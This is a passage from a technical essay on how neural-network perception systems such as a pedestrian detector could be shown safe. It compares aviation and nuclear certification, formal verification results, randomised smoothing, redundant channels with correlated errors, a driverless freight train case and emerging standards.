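Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet all the objectives only at level D, where the objectives for detailed requirements do not apply. Developers at that level still have to plan, keep records and test against the overall requirements, such as SMIRK's limit on missed pedestrians. Much of the technical evidence is therefore black-box testing. Aviation accepts this for software whose failure would be a minor problem for the crew. A pedestrian detector whose errors could kill people would belong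 at a higher level, unless other parts of the car could make up for those errors.

Nuclear power is a better precedent. Rushby explains that nuclear regulators have traditionally given no credit for how engineers wrote a reactor's shutdown software. They rely on random tests that reproduce the operational profile, which can show that the system fails less than once in every 1,000, or perhaps 10,000, times it has to act. These tests don't require readable code, so testers could apply the same method to a neural network.

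The permitted failure rate suits a system that rarely has to act. An emergency-braking system like SMIRK is similar to a reactor shutdown system in this respect, because a human drives and the system intervenes only when a collision is imminent. One failure in 10,000 emergencies might be excellent for such a system. At the same rate, a driverless car that had to react to a hundred pedestrians a day would fail to react to one every hundred days on average.

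### Good practice and the probability of perfection

Critics of DO-178B noticed early that the tolerated failure rate at level A is a hundredth of that at level B, yet developers have to meet only one more objective, with some additional independent checks. Nobody had explained how this extra work makes failures a hundred times rarer.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited a criticism they first made in 1990. In their summary, DO-178B requires a very low probability of failure, recognises that nobody can demonstrate it, and so adopts "some other, insufficient method of certification". They acknowledge that some people called this a caricature. They argue that good practice is a sensible way to build software but does not guarantee any particular failure rate, and that the industry has collected little evidence on how well its practices work.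 It does not even record how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

Some defenders of DO-178B have argued that because nobody can demonstrate the required rate, regulators were right to certify software without a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reply that regulators could instead admit limited confidence in a new system or openly accept a higher risk. Regulators face the same choice with driverless cars.

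Littlewood and Strigini do think that good practice can support a belief that a program has no faults, because reviews, coverage and traceability all aim to remove faults altogether. The probability of perfection is the degree of belief that a program will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. A perfect program in this sense meets the requirements that the engineers should have written, so a program that faithfully follows bad requirements is imperfect.

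Rushby shows how this belief connects to the probability of failure. A program is either perfect or imperfect, and a perfect one never fails, which leaves

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure given imperfect).

Nuclear regulators in effect set the first factor to 1 by assuming that the software has faults, and they require tests to show that the second factor is below, say, 1/1,000. If they accepted that careful development leaves only a 1/10 chance of any dangerous fault, tests would only have to show that the second factor is below 1/100 to reach the same result, which would take about a tenth as many tests.

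Aviation certification, by contrast, gives software no credit for test flights. It assumes that an imperfect program will fail, which sets the second factor, the chance of failure given imperfection, to 1. The first factor, the chance that the program is imperfect, must then meet the level A target alone, so only about one program in a billion could be imperfect. Rushby does not believe this, because the known incidents suggest to him a failure rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. If extensive testing of the whole aircraft has reduced the second factor to 10⁻³, the first need only be about 10⁻⁴, which is far more credible.

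Even a moderate probability of perfection is useful over a long period. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give the example of a system that must act 10,000 times in its life. To be 90% sure that it will never fail, one could show that its probability of failure per use is at most 1 in 100,000. A 90% probability of perfection gives the same assurance without the need to show a failure rate.

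They also combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a fleet of cars has used a system for a year without a dangerous failure. Let P be the probability, judged before the year began, that the system is perfect, and let x be the chance that an imperfect system would get through a year. The probability that the same fleet gets through a second year is then

R = [P + (1 − P)x²] / [P + (1 − P)x].

Nobody knows x, so a cautious assessor takes the value that makes R smallest. If P is 0.5, the worst value of x is about 0.41 and R is about 0.83. If P is 0.9, R is at least 0.97. But if P is 0, the formula reduces to R = x, which could be close to zero because the good first year might have been luck. An assessor can get a better answer by making further assumptions about x, but has to justify them.

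For a perception network taken by itself, P, the probability that it makes no errors, is 0. SMIRK's detector, for example, missed some pedestrians in its final test. The first factor in Rushby's formula is therefore 1, and good development practice cannot reduce it.

A missed frame is not an accident, so the complete braking system could in principle be perfect even though its detector is not. Showing this would require evidence that the detector's errors never last long enough to cause a crash in any situation the car might meet, which is hard to argue because the detector is opaque. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes the view that driverless-car software cannot be free of faults because it relies on imperfect machine learning. Its calculations therefore assume that the probability of a fatal event per mile is always above zero, and the engineering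 goal becomes "safe enough" instead of perfect.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same reasoning to AI in general. They argue that confidence in aircraft software came from good reasons to expect very few faults, followed by a feasible amount of testing, and never from testing alone. Engineers lack such reasons for machine-learned components, especially those used for perception. Their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), recommends treating these components as untrusted black boxes and checking their outputs while the system runs. Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer conventional software for these checks because it could have a high probability of perfection, but they concede that a check on perception may itself need AI.

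The precedent of certified software shows that regulators can reasonably approve a system without testing every input, but it does not support approving a neural network on aviation's terms, because most of the evidence that aviation relies on is unavailable for networks. That leaves the nuclear regulators' approach, which requires the measured failure rate to be low enough without relying on knowledge of how the system works internally.

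### The comparison with a driving test

People also qualify to drive by passing a short test of their outward behaviour. In Britain, an examiner watches a learner drive for about 40 minutes, on a few roads and in that day's weather, without knowing anything about the learner's brain. The only direct test of perception is reading a number plate from 20 metres. Defenders of testing ask why, if this is enough for a human, a network that has passed tests on millions of images should need more.

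The examiner can rely on such a short test because the learner is human. Anyone old enough to take it has spent many years recognising people in the rain, behind parked cars and in unfamiliar clothes. The examiner has also met thousands of other people and knows roughly how human sight fails, so reading one number plate is enough to show whether the learner needs glasses. The rest of the test covers what people do not learn simply by growing up, such as handling the car and obeying the rules.

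A driving examiner who sees a person stop for one pedestrian knows enough about people to assume safely that a different coat would have made no difference. Adversarial examples show that nobody has comparable background knowledge about a neural network, so testers need to check that assumption too.

The comparison has some force against anyone who demands certainty. Societies license 18-year-olds knowing that some will crash, and a network can be tested for much longer than any learner driver. Cars with the same software and sensors run the same network, so test results from one car apply to the others, but any fault the tests miss will also be in all of them.

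## The case that safety needs mathematical proof

A driving examiner can use knowledge of people to judge what a short test leaves out. For a neural network, advocates of formal verification want to use a mathematical proof instead. The proof guarantees that the network behaves as specified on every input it covers, including untested inputs and those chosen by an attacker.

Two overlapping groups hold that safety-critical networks need such guarantees. One is researchers who write verification programs and have compared them every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call formal guarantees essential for certifying networks in safety-critical uses. The other group includes well-known AI researchers such as Yoshua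 Bengio and Stuart Russell, who with 15 co-authors make the same case for AI in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024).

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But the estimate holds only while driving conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them. An attacker may also be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They take bridge building as their model of progress. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

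"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. The result can be a full proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm.

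### A proof for two pixels

A toy detector shows how a verifier works. It takes an image of two pixels, with brightness x and y between 0 and 1. It has two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are neurons that output their sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. The first neuron's sum is x − y and the second's is y − x. The detector's score is 0.3 minus both outputs, and a positive score means "pedestrian". If both pixels are 0.5, both neurons output 0 and the score is 0.3.

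Suppose the developers want to prove that the answer stays "pedestrian" if each pixel changes by up to 0.1. The defined set then contains every pair of values between 0.4 and 0.6. The verifier starts by calculating the range of each neuron's output. The difference x − y lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first and second neurons each output a value between 0 and 0.2. The score therefore lies between 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1 and 0.3. Because the lower end is negative, the verifier has not yet proved that the answer stays "pedestrian".

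The bound is too loose because it allows both neurons to output 0.2 at once, which is impossible because each pixel would have to be brighter than the other. The verifier rules this out by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least y, the second neuron outputs 0, so the score is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If x is less than y, the first neuron outputs 0, and the score is again at least 0.1. The two cases cover the whole set, so the property holds.

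If each pixel could change by 0.2, the image with x = 0.7 and y = 0.3 would score 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the verifier would report it as a counterexample. On large networks, the verifier may run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

### Why exact verification can take exponential time

In the worst case, a verifier has to check every combination of on and off neurons separately. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each network had 300 of these neurons, called ReLUs, so there are up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations.

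They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method can always quickly find a counterexample or show that none exists. Such a method would also make it possible to solve a large family of other hard problems quickly.

The proof uses ReLUs to encode a logic puzzle with many conditions, such as "A or B or not C", that must all be true at once. Inputs a, b and c between 0 and 1 stand for the three statements, with 1 for true. The quantity a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero rules out values in between. ReLU(c − a − b) is then zero exactly when "A or B or not C" holds. A network can compute one such number for every statement and every condition. Proving that these numbers are never all zero is therefore equivalent to proving that the puzzle has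 no solution.

This result concerns the worst case. Reluplex proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, and its search could ignore many of the 300 ReLUs in each network. Other tools at the time could handle only 10 to 20 neurons in a single layer. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in less than two minutes per problem. Four verifiers also solved all 100 logic puzzles that the organisers had encoded as networks.

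### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, up from 16 sets in the round that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The limits ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image network. Every verifier ran on a rented machine with at most one graphics processor.

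The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It replaces plain intervals with linear formulas that preserve some of the relations between neurons, so it needs fewer splits. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

The 94% is a poor guide to perception networks, because nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with only 30 inputs. The winner's results on image classifiers vary much more:

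| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, for ordinary photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two networks for CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| One network for TinyImageNet, with slightly larger photographs | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
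| Two vision transformers, a newer design | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size does not determine how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has over a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, so most neurons cannot switch on or off. The transformers use operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformer set also excludes problems that a simple method could prove and those with easily found counterexamples, so the shares in the table do not predict success on ordinary images.

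The traffic-sign results are the least encouraging for driving. No verifier proved any of the 45 properties, and for 36 of them α,β-CROWN found an altered image that changed the network's answer. The networks were unusual because their weights were mostly limited to +1 and −1, and some of the properties allowed fairly large changes to the image.

The closest match to SMIRK's pedestrian detector was a cut-down version of YOLO, an earlier member of the same family of object detectors. The property to be proved was that at least one box would still report the same object with enough confidence after any change to the pixels within the stated bound. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 images, with an average time limit of five minutes per image. However, these images measured 52 by 52 pixels, and SMIRK's contain over 130 times as many values.

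A verifier is a program and can itself be wrong. One entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems but gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the transformer set may not expose false proofs. Even the winner gave one wrong or unsupported answer. Many verifiers produce proofs that hold for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a proof may fail for inputs very close to the boundary. The organisers want verifiers to eventually output proofs that other programs can check.

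### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network altogether. The user adds random noise to every pixel of an image, runs the network on many such noisy copies, and takes the most common label as the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) shows that this majority answer cannot change anywhere within a distance R of the original image, where

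R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of any other label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1.

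Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 900 of 1,000 noisy copies "pedestrian". Then, with 99.9% confidence, p₁ is at least about 0.87, so p₂ is at most about 0.13, and the formula gives R ≈ 0.56. The guarantee is probabilistic because there is a 0.1% chance that the sample is unrepresentative enough to make the bound on p₁ too high.

Smoothing is in effect a black-box test that supports conclusions about untested images. The noise provides an otherwise missing reason to expect the same answer for neighbouring images, because similar images produce almost the same mixture of noisy copies. The guarantee covers only the majority answer across those copies, so the car would have to use the smoothed version of the network on the road. With 1,000 copies per image and SMIRK's ten images a second, the network would have to run 10,000 times a second.

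Researchers measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test images that get the right label with a guarantee that the label won't change within a given distance. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the 2019 paper reached 49% at a distance of 127/255, or about 0.5. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised this to 56%. Carlini and colleagues later reached 71% at a distance of 0.5 by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classifying the images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on their method with a classifier that is right on 88.6% of unaltered photographs, so accuracy is still considerably lower when the guarantee is required.

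A distance of 127/255 is also very small. The guarantee covers changing about 16,000 (127² = 16,129) of the 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet picture of the usual size by one level each, which nobody would notice, but not changing all of them by one level.

### Stability around an image is not recognition

Nearly all these results show that the network's answer stays the same for images close to a given one. Critics object that a driver needs to know whether the network detects pedestrians, which these results don't show. If a detector misses a woman in a dark coat, a verifier may be able to prove that it also misses her in every slightly altered version of the picture. One of the vision transformers in the competition labels only 60% of unaltered images correctly.

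Requiring the correct label fixes this problem, but only around images that somebody has labelled. When the woman takes one step, far more pixels change than the proofs cover. Enlarging the defined set helps only up to a point, because a large enough set includes pictures of the same street without her, which need a different answer, and nobody can specify in pixels where the answer should change.

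The objection shows that such proofs cannot support claim (a), that the system makes no dangerous error on any input. They are more useful for claim (d), because they rule out every attack within the stated bound.

### Proofs about the scene and the moving vehicle

Verification researchers have replied by describing the defined set in terms of the scene. In one group of competition problems, a camera moves slightly in a room. The verifier receives the range of values each pixel takes during the movement and must prove that the network still recognises the object. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of these 100 problems, but the movements were around a hundredth of a millimetre, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. For aircraft landing, *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses camera geometry to calculate what the runway looks like from each position.

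A more ambitious reply is to prove something about the vehicle's path. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* for a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second down a runway in a flight simulator. A network uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres (p) and the angle in degrees between its heading and the runway (θ). A rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. For example, an aircraft 5 metres to one side and parallel to the centre line steers 3.7 degrees back towards it.

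The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line. Stating this property is easy, but defining which pictures the camera might produce is harder. The researchers trained a second network, a generator, on 10,000 simulator pictures to draw the runway for any given p and θ. Two further inputs vary details such as the visible part of the dashed centre line. They connected the generator to the perception network. The combined network takes four numbers and outputs an estimate of the aircraft's position and heading, so the verifier no longer has to define a set of images.

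The proof divides all combinations of p and θ into 16,384 cells (128 × 128). For each cell, the verifier calculates the smallest and largest steering angles that any picture from the generator could cause. The equations of motion then give the cells the aircraft could reach next. A program marks every cell that lies off the runway, then marks every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and repeats the second step until there are no more cells to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never leave the runway.

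The unmarked cells covered every starting position on the runway, as long as the aircraft was not pointing too far off course. A second calculation showed that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees would be near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there. This guarantees the aircraft's behaviour even though the network's estimates are noisy.

To make the proof feasible, the researchers reduced the pictures to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The originals were 200 by 360 pixels in colour, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). All the training pictures came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. The researchers also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs after they found strange pictures at its edges in early results. This was reasonable, but it shows how much a proof can depend on which inputs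 the defined set includes.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied similar methods to emergency braking, a task much like SMIRK's. A simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and its camera produces 32-by-32-pixel images. Using a grey-image generator from earlier work, they settled all 10,000 combinations of distance and speed, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 unsafe. An earlier method had left 38% undecided. The network probably didn't cause most of the unsafe cases, because with the braking strength given in the paper, a car could not stop in time in nearly a third of the combinations even if it braked fully at once.

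The calculation took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. For colour images, the researchers have so far settled just over 80% of the combinations. More accurate networks were also harder to verify. In ten hours, the verifier proved 120 small cells safe with a simple perception network, but only 10 with a network whose distance estimates had less than half the error.

Both studies prove safety for images from a generator. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces. Critics of guaranteed safe AI make the same point about world models in general. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that it matches the real world. Andrew Dickson is extremely sceptical in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs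 will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach against both criticisms. The 2024 proposal already allows for uncertainty about the world, since it permits several world models at once and recommends that they err on the side of caution. Moving the problem can also be worthwhile if the problem becomes easier to check. For example, Katz, Corso and colleagues measured the distance from each of their 10,000 simulator pictures to the nearest picture their generator could produce. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle.

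Those 10,000 pictures are still only a sample. To conclude that the generator covers everything the camera might see on a runway, engineers have to generalize from tested images to untested ones, as they do when they test the perception network itself. Bridge builders also generalize from samples, since the reliability of their equations depends on strength tests of the steel, but a few numbers describe a steel beam far better than they describe a street.

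## The case for combining tests with design limits and other evidence

Bridge builders also allow for what their samples may have missed. They make beams stronger than their equations require, limit the weight of lorries using the bridge, and inspect it after it opens. Most standards bodies and safety engineers would treat a perception network similarly. They consider testing necessary but never sufficient, so the argument for safety should rely on it only to a limited extent.

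Engineers set out this argument in a safety case, which starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each has evidence. For a system like SMIRK, they might divide the claim that the car brakes in time into claims about the radar, the network and the brakes. The detector's score on test images is evidence only for the claim about the network. That claim also needs evidence that the test images resemble what the camera will record on the road.

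When tests are only one part of the safety argument, they have to establish less. If other parts of the vehicle can make up for most of the network's errors, the network may be good enough even if it misses one object in 25, and engineers can check a miss rate like that with a few thousand labelled images.

### What each kind of evidence adds

A narrow operational design domain removes some hazards before testing begins. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning et al., 2023) examines a driverless freight train on ordinary European lines. The signalling system already keeps other trains off its track, so the cameras only have to find unexpected objects such as people, fallen trees or cars on a level crossing. The researchers limit the train to 120 km/h because they know of no reliable failure figures for camera systems on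 faster trains. They consider it infeasible for now to show that driverless high-speed passenger trains are safe. A robotaxi's design domain can exclude far fewer hazards, because the car shares the street with other traffic and pedestrians.

Checking the training data can reveal mistakes that tests would miss. Peleska and colleagues mention networks that based their answers on watermarks or the name of a photo studio. Such a network could score well on test images from the same source, because they would contain the same marks. Asking where the images came from makes the mistake easier to find. Similarly, a list of the figures in SMIRK's training images would have revealed the lack of children without any testing.

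A run-time monitor checks the network's inputs or outputs while the vehicle is moving. Some monitors compare each image with the training images, as SMIRK's does. Others check whether the network gives several labels nearly the same score, which indicates uncertainty. A camera system can also detect when dense fog blocks its view, because the fog produces a series of identical images without recognisable shapes. The freight train responds to such warnings by slowing down, handing over to a remote operator, or stopping until a driver boards. This works well on a railway, where the signalling protects a stationary train, but stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway may increase the danger.

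Monitors make errors too. If a monitor wrongly rejected one image in a thousand, it would interrupt a system taking ten images a second about once every 100 seconds on average. Designers can reduce these interruptions by waiting for several suspicious images in a row or making the monitor less sensitive, but both let more real errors through. SMIRK's monitor removed most false detections but caused the system to miss many more pedestrians. A monitor that catches nine out of ten dangerous errors usefully cuts them to a tenth, but its developers have to establish that figure with unfamiliar images that somebody thought of in advance.

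Monitoring a large fleet after release captures rare events that nobody thought to test, and the records show whether the testers assumed the right operational profile. But the first sign of a fault may be an accident, so although monitoring is useful for correcting a safety case, it does not justify releasing a vehicle with a weak one.

### Redundancy and correlated errors

Redundancy offers the largest potential gain. Suppose a car has two channels, each with its own sensor and network, and brakes if either detects an object. Suppose also that each channel misses 1 object in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object 1 time in 100 million (1/10,000 × 1/10,000).

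The saving in tests is just as large. If neither channel missed anything, about 37,000 labelled objects per channel would be enough to show both miss rates with 95% confidence. Testing the pair directly for a joint miss rate of 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million objects.

Misses are independent if a miss by one channel makes a miss by the other no more likely. Two networks that process camera images may well both overlook a person in dark clothes in front of a dark hedge. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, describe this dependence with a correlation coefficient, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the channels always fail together. When each channel misses an object with a small probability p,

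P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p².

For small p, ρ is roughly the chance that the second channel also misses an object that the first has missed. The table applies the formula to two channels that each miss 1 in 10,000 objects. Gottschalk and colleagues measured all the correlations in the table except 0 and 0.01.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Objects that both channels miss | Improvement over one channel |
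|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 0.01 | An example of very weak correlation | 1 in 990,000 | 99 times |
| 0.15 | Networks with different views, trained to fail on different objects | 1 in 67,000 | 6.7 times |
| 0.25 | Networks with different views | 1 in 40,000 | 4 times |
| 0.57 | Networks trained on different images of letters | 1 in 17,500 | 1.8 times |
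| 0.74 | Networks trained on the same small photographs | 1 in 13,500 | 1.4 times |

A correlation of 0.01 is enough to remove 99% of the gain. The measured correlations come from small networks that made far more errors than 1 in 10,000, and better networks might have different correlations. The lower rows therefore illustrate the size of the effect but are not predictions of a real car's performance.

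Most of the experiments used handwritten letters and tiny photographs. Giving two networks different layouts or starting weights barely changed the correlation between their errors. Training them on separate images reduced it from 0.71 to about 0.58 for letters, and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for photographs. The letter networks trained on separate images were each wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 1% of the images, but the measured correlation implies about 6%.

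Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to reduce the correlation by penalising pairs of networks during training for making the same mistake. With a heavy penalty, the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Showing each of five networks three-dimensional digits from a different angle worked better, giving an average correlation of about 0.25 without any penalty. This suggests that two networks, one using a camera and the other a radar, would fail together less often than two sharing a camera, although the experiments included no real radar.

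The researchers sorted the letters into eight equal groups by how uncertain the networks were. In the four groups where the networks were most confident, the correlation between their errors was at least 0.96. Such errors are probably rare, but when they happen, both networks are confident and wrong. A monitor that checks for low confidence or for disagreement between the networks would miss them.

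Developers could try to show by testing that the correlation is low enough. To keep most of the gain in the example, the correlation has to be about 1/10,000 or less. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of test objects, so showing this would take roughly 270 million objects, nearly as many as testing the pair directly would take.

The researchers' estimates for fatal perception errors in cars show the same problem. Under their most favourable assumptions, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them raises it to about 37 billion.

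Engineers therefore have to support the claim of independence partly by explaining how the channels work. A radar measures reflected radio waves, so darkness does not affect it. This is the kind of reason Dijkstra wanted for the adder, and it can justify more confidence than the tests alone. It does not rule out every shared cause of failure, since a small child in dark clothes may be hard to see and also reflect radio waves weakly.

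### A full example from the railways

Peleska and colleagues apply all this to one system. The hazard is that the obstacle detector reports a clear track when an obstacle is on it. They accept this at most once in ten million hours of operation, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. They consider this strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train, and they exclude driverless trains carrying dangerous cargo.

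The detector consists of three modules, each with two cameras. One camera feeds a neural network and the other feeds conventional image-processing software. A module reports an obstacle if either of these two channels finds one. If the three modules disagree, the train makes an emergency stop. The train therefore continues towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it or the electronics that compare the modules' results fail.

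The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. The researchers know of no reports of miss rates below 2%, so this is not an especially pessimistic figure. If the errors are independent, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of obstacles, and all three modules miss 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion. The train meets an obstacle or unusable images twice a day, which gives

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

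This is about 300 times better than the target. The example shows how small a role testing can play in a safety case. If a channel's true miss rate is 3%, a test with 3,000 obstacles will usually show that the rate is below 4%. The drawback is that the train stops often, because a false alarm from a single channel can halt it.

#### Testing by class

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) supplements random tests with a white-box method that uses the network's weights to sort images into classes. Two images that the network classifies as obstacles belong to the same class if the pixels of one can change gradually into those of the other without changing the network's output at any step. They belong to different classes if every gradual change from one to the other passes through images that the network classifies as clear.

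Testers then draw random obstacle pictures until they have at least one from every known class. With 100 equally common classes, this takes 519 pictures on average. If many pictures fit none of the classes, the developers retrain the network and start again. Otherwise, the test limits how common an undiscovered class is likely to be. For example, a class that makes up one in a thousand obstacle pictures has a 95% chance of appearing within 3,000 pictures.

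Unlike black-box testing alone, the classes give a reason to expect the same output for untested pictures as for tested ones in the same class, but they do not guarantee that this output is correct. Peleska and colleagues acknowledge that networks often group images differently from people, so a person still has to judge whether the pictures in a class show obstacles. They had tried their class-finding method only on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed.

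#### How much depends on independence

The figure of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ holds only if the channels fail independently. To check this, the researchers propose finding the pixels that led each channel to its answer. One channel might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. If a statistical test shows that the two sets of pixels are related, the developers retrain the network.

This check is sensible but indirect. Two channels that look at different parts of a car can still both miss it when a bush hides most of it. A statistical test that finds no relation between the channels' errors does not prove there is none, and the calculation needs any such relation to be extremely weak.

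Suppose the second module misses 15% of the obstacles that the first misses, and the third misses 15% of those that both miss. This rate matches the lowest average correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues measured with different views. The fraction of obstacles that all three modules miss is then 0.0016 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.000036, and the hazard rate is 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 30 times the tolerable rate. To meet the target, both percentages would have to be below about 2.7%.

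A direct test of the complete detector would need about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss, which is hardly possible with real objects on real tracks. The argument for the train's safety therefore depends mainly on whether engineers can use the modules' design to justify treating them as independent. This justification would be much easier if one or two modules used radar or laser sensors instead of cameras, as the researchers also suggest.

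### What the rules ask of testing

Existing railway standards alone could not support this argument. The European standard EN 50129 lets engineers use redundancy to protect against random hardware faults, but a poorly trained network makes systematic errors. Peleska and colleagues therefore also use two newer standards, UL 4600 and ISO 21448.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. Developers must identify the hazards at every stage from sensing to braking and explain how the design reduces them. The standard sets no numerical target for the network. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers cars that work as designed but have an inadequate design, such as a detector that overlooks people in unusual clothes. Developers test known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.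 ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification from 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including the choice of training data and monitoring in use.

Aviation is still working on its equivalent of DO-178C for machine learning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, name perception in poor visibility as one of the problems the industry hopes to solve with machine learning. Warwick reports in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE concluded in 2021 that existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. Their joint committee has since drafted a new standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September of that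 year. SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives 31 December 2026.

A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance on systems that assist a human or work alongside one. Applicants should show that their data represent the operational design domain and that the network performs well on held-out data. Testing is thus one part of a process that starts with data collection.

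The new UN rules for driverless vehicles follow the same approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must submit a safety case and test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. UN News adds that they must show that their test environments are credible, record safety-relevant data and keep monitoring performance after release.

These rules contain no single pass mark, as the law firm Sidley pointed out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

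One of the two UN texts, Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026 because its six-month objection period was still running. According to the United Nations, the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the participating countries object. Guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide is also very recent; GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a version dated 13 November. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology.

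### Whether a safety case can be argued to any conclusion

Without a pass mark, much depends on the people who write the safety case and those who judge it. Critics say that a manufacturer who has already decided to sell a vehicle will find an argument that it is safe. Their standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably touched a hot air duct.

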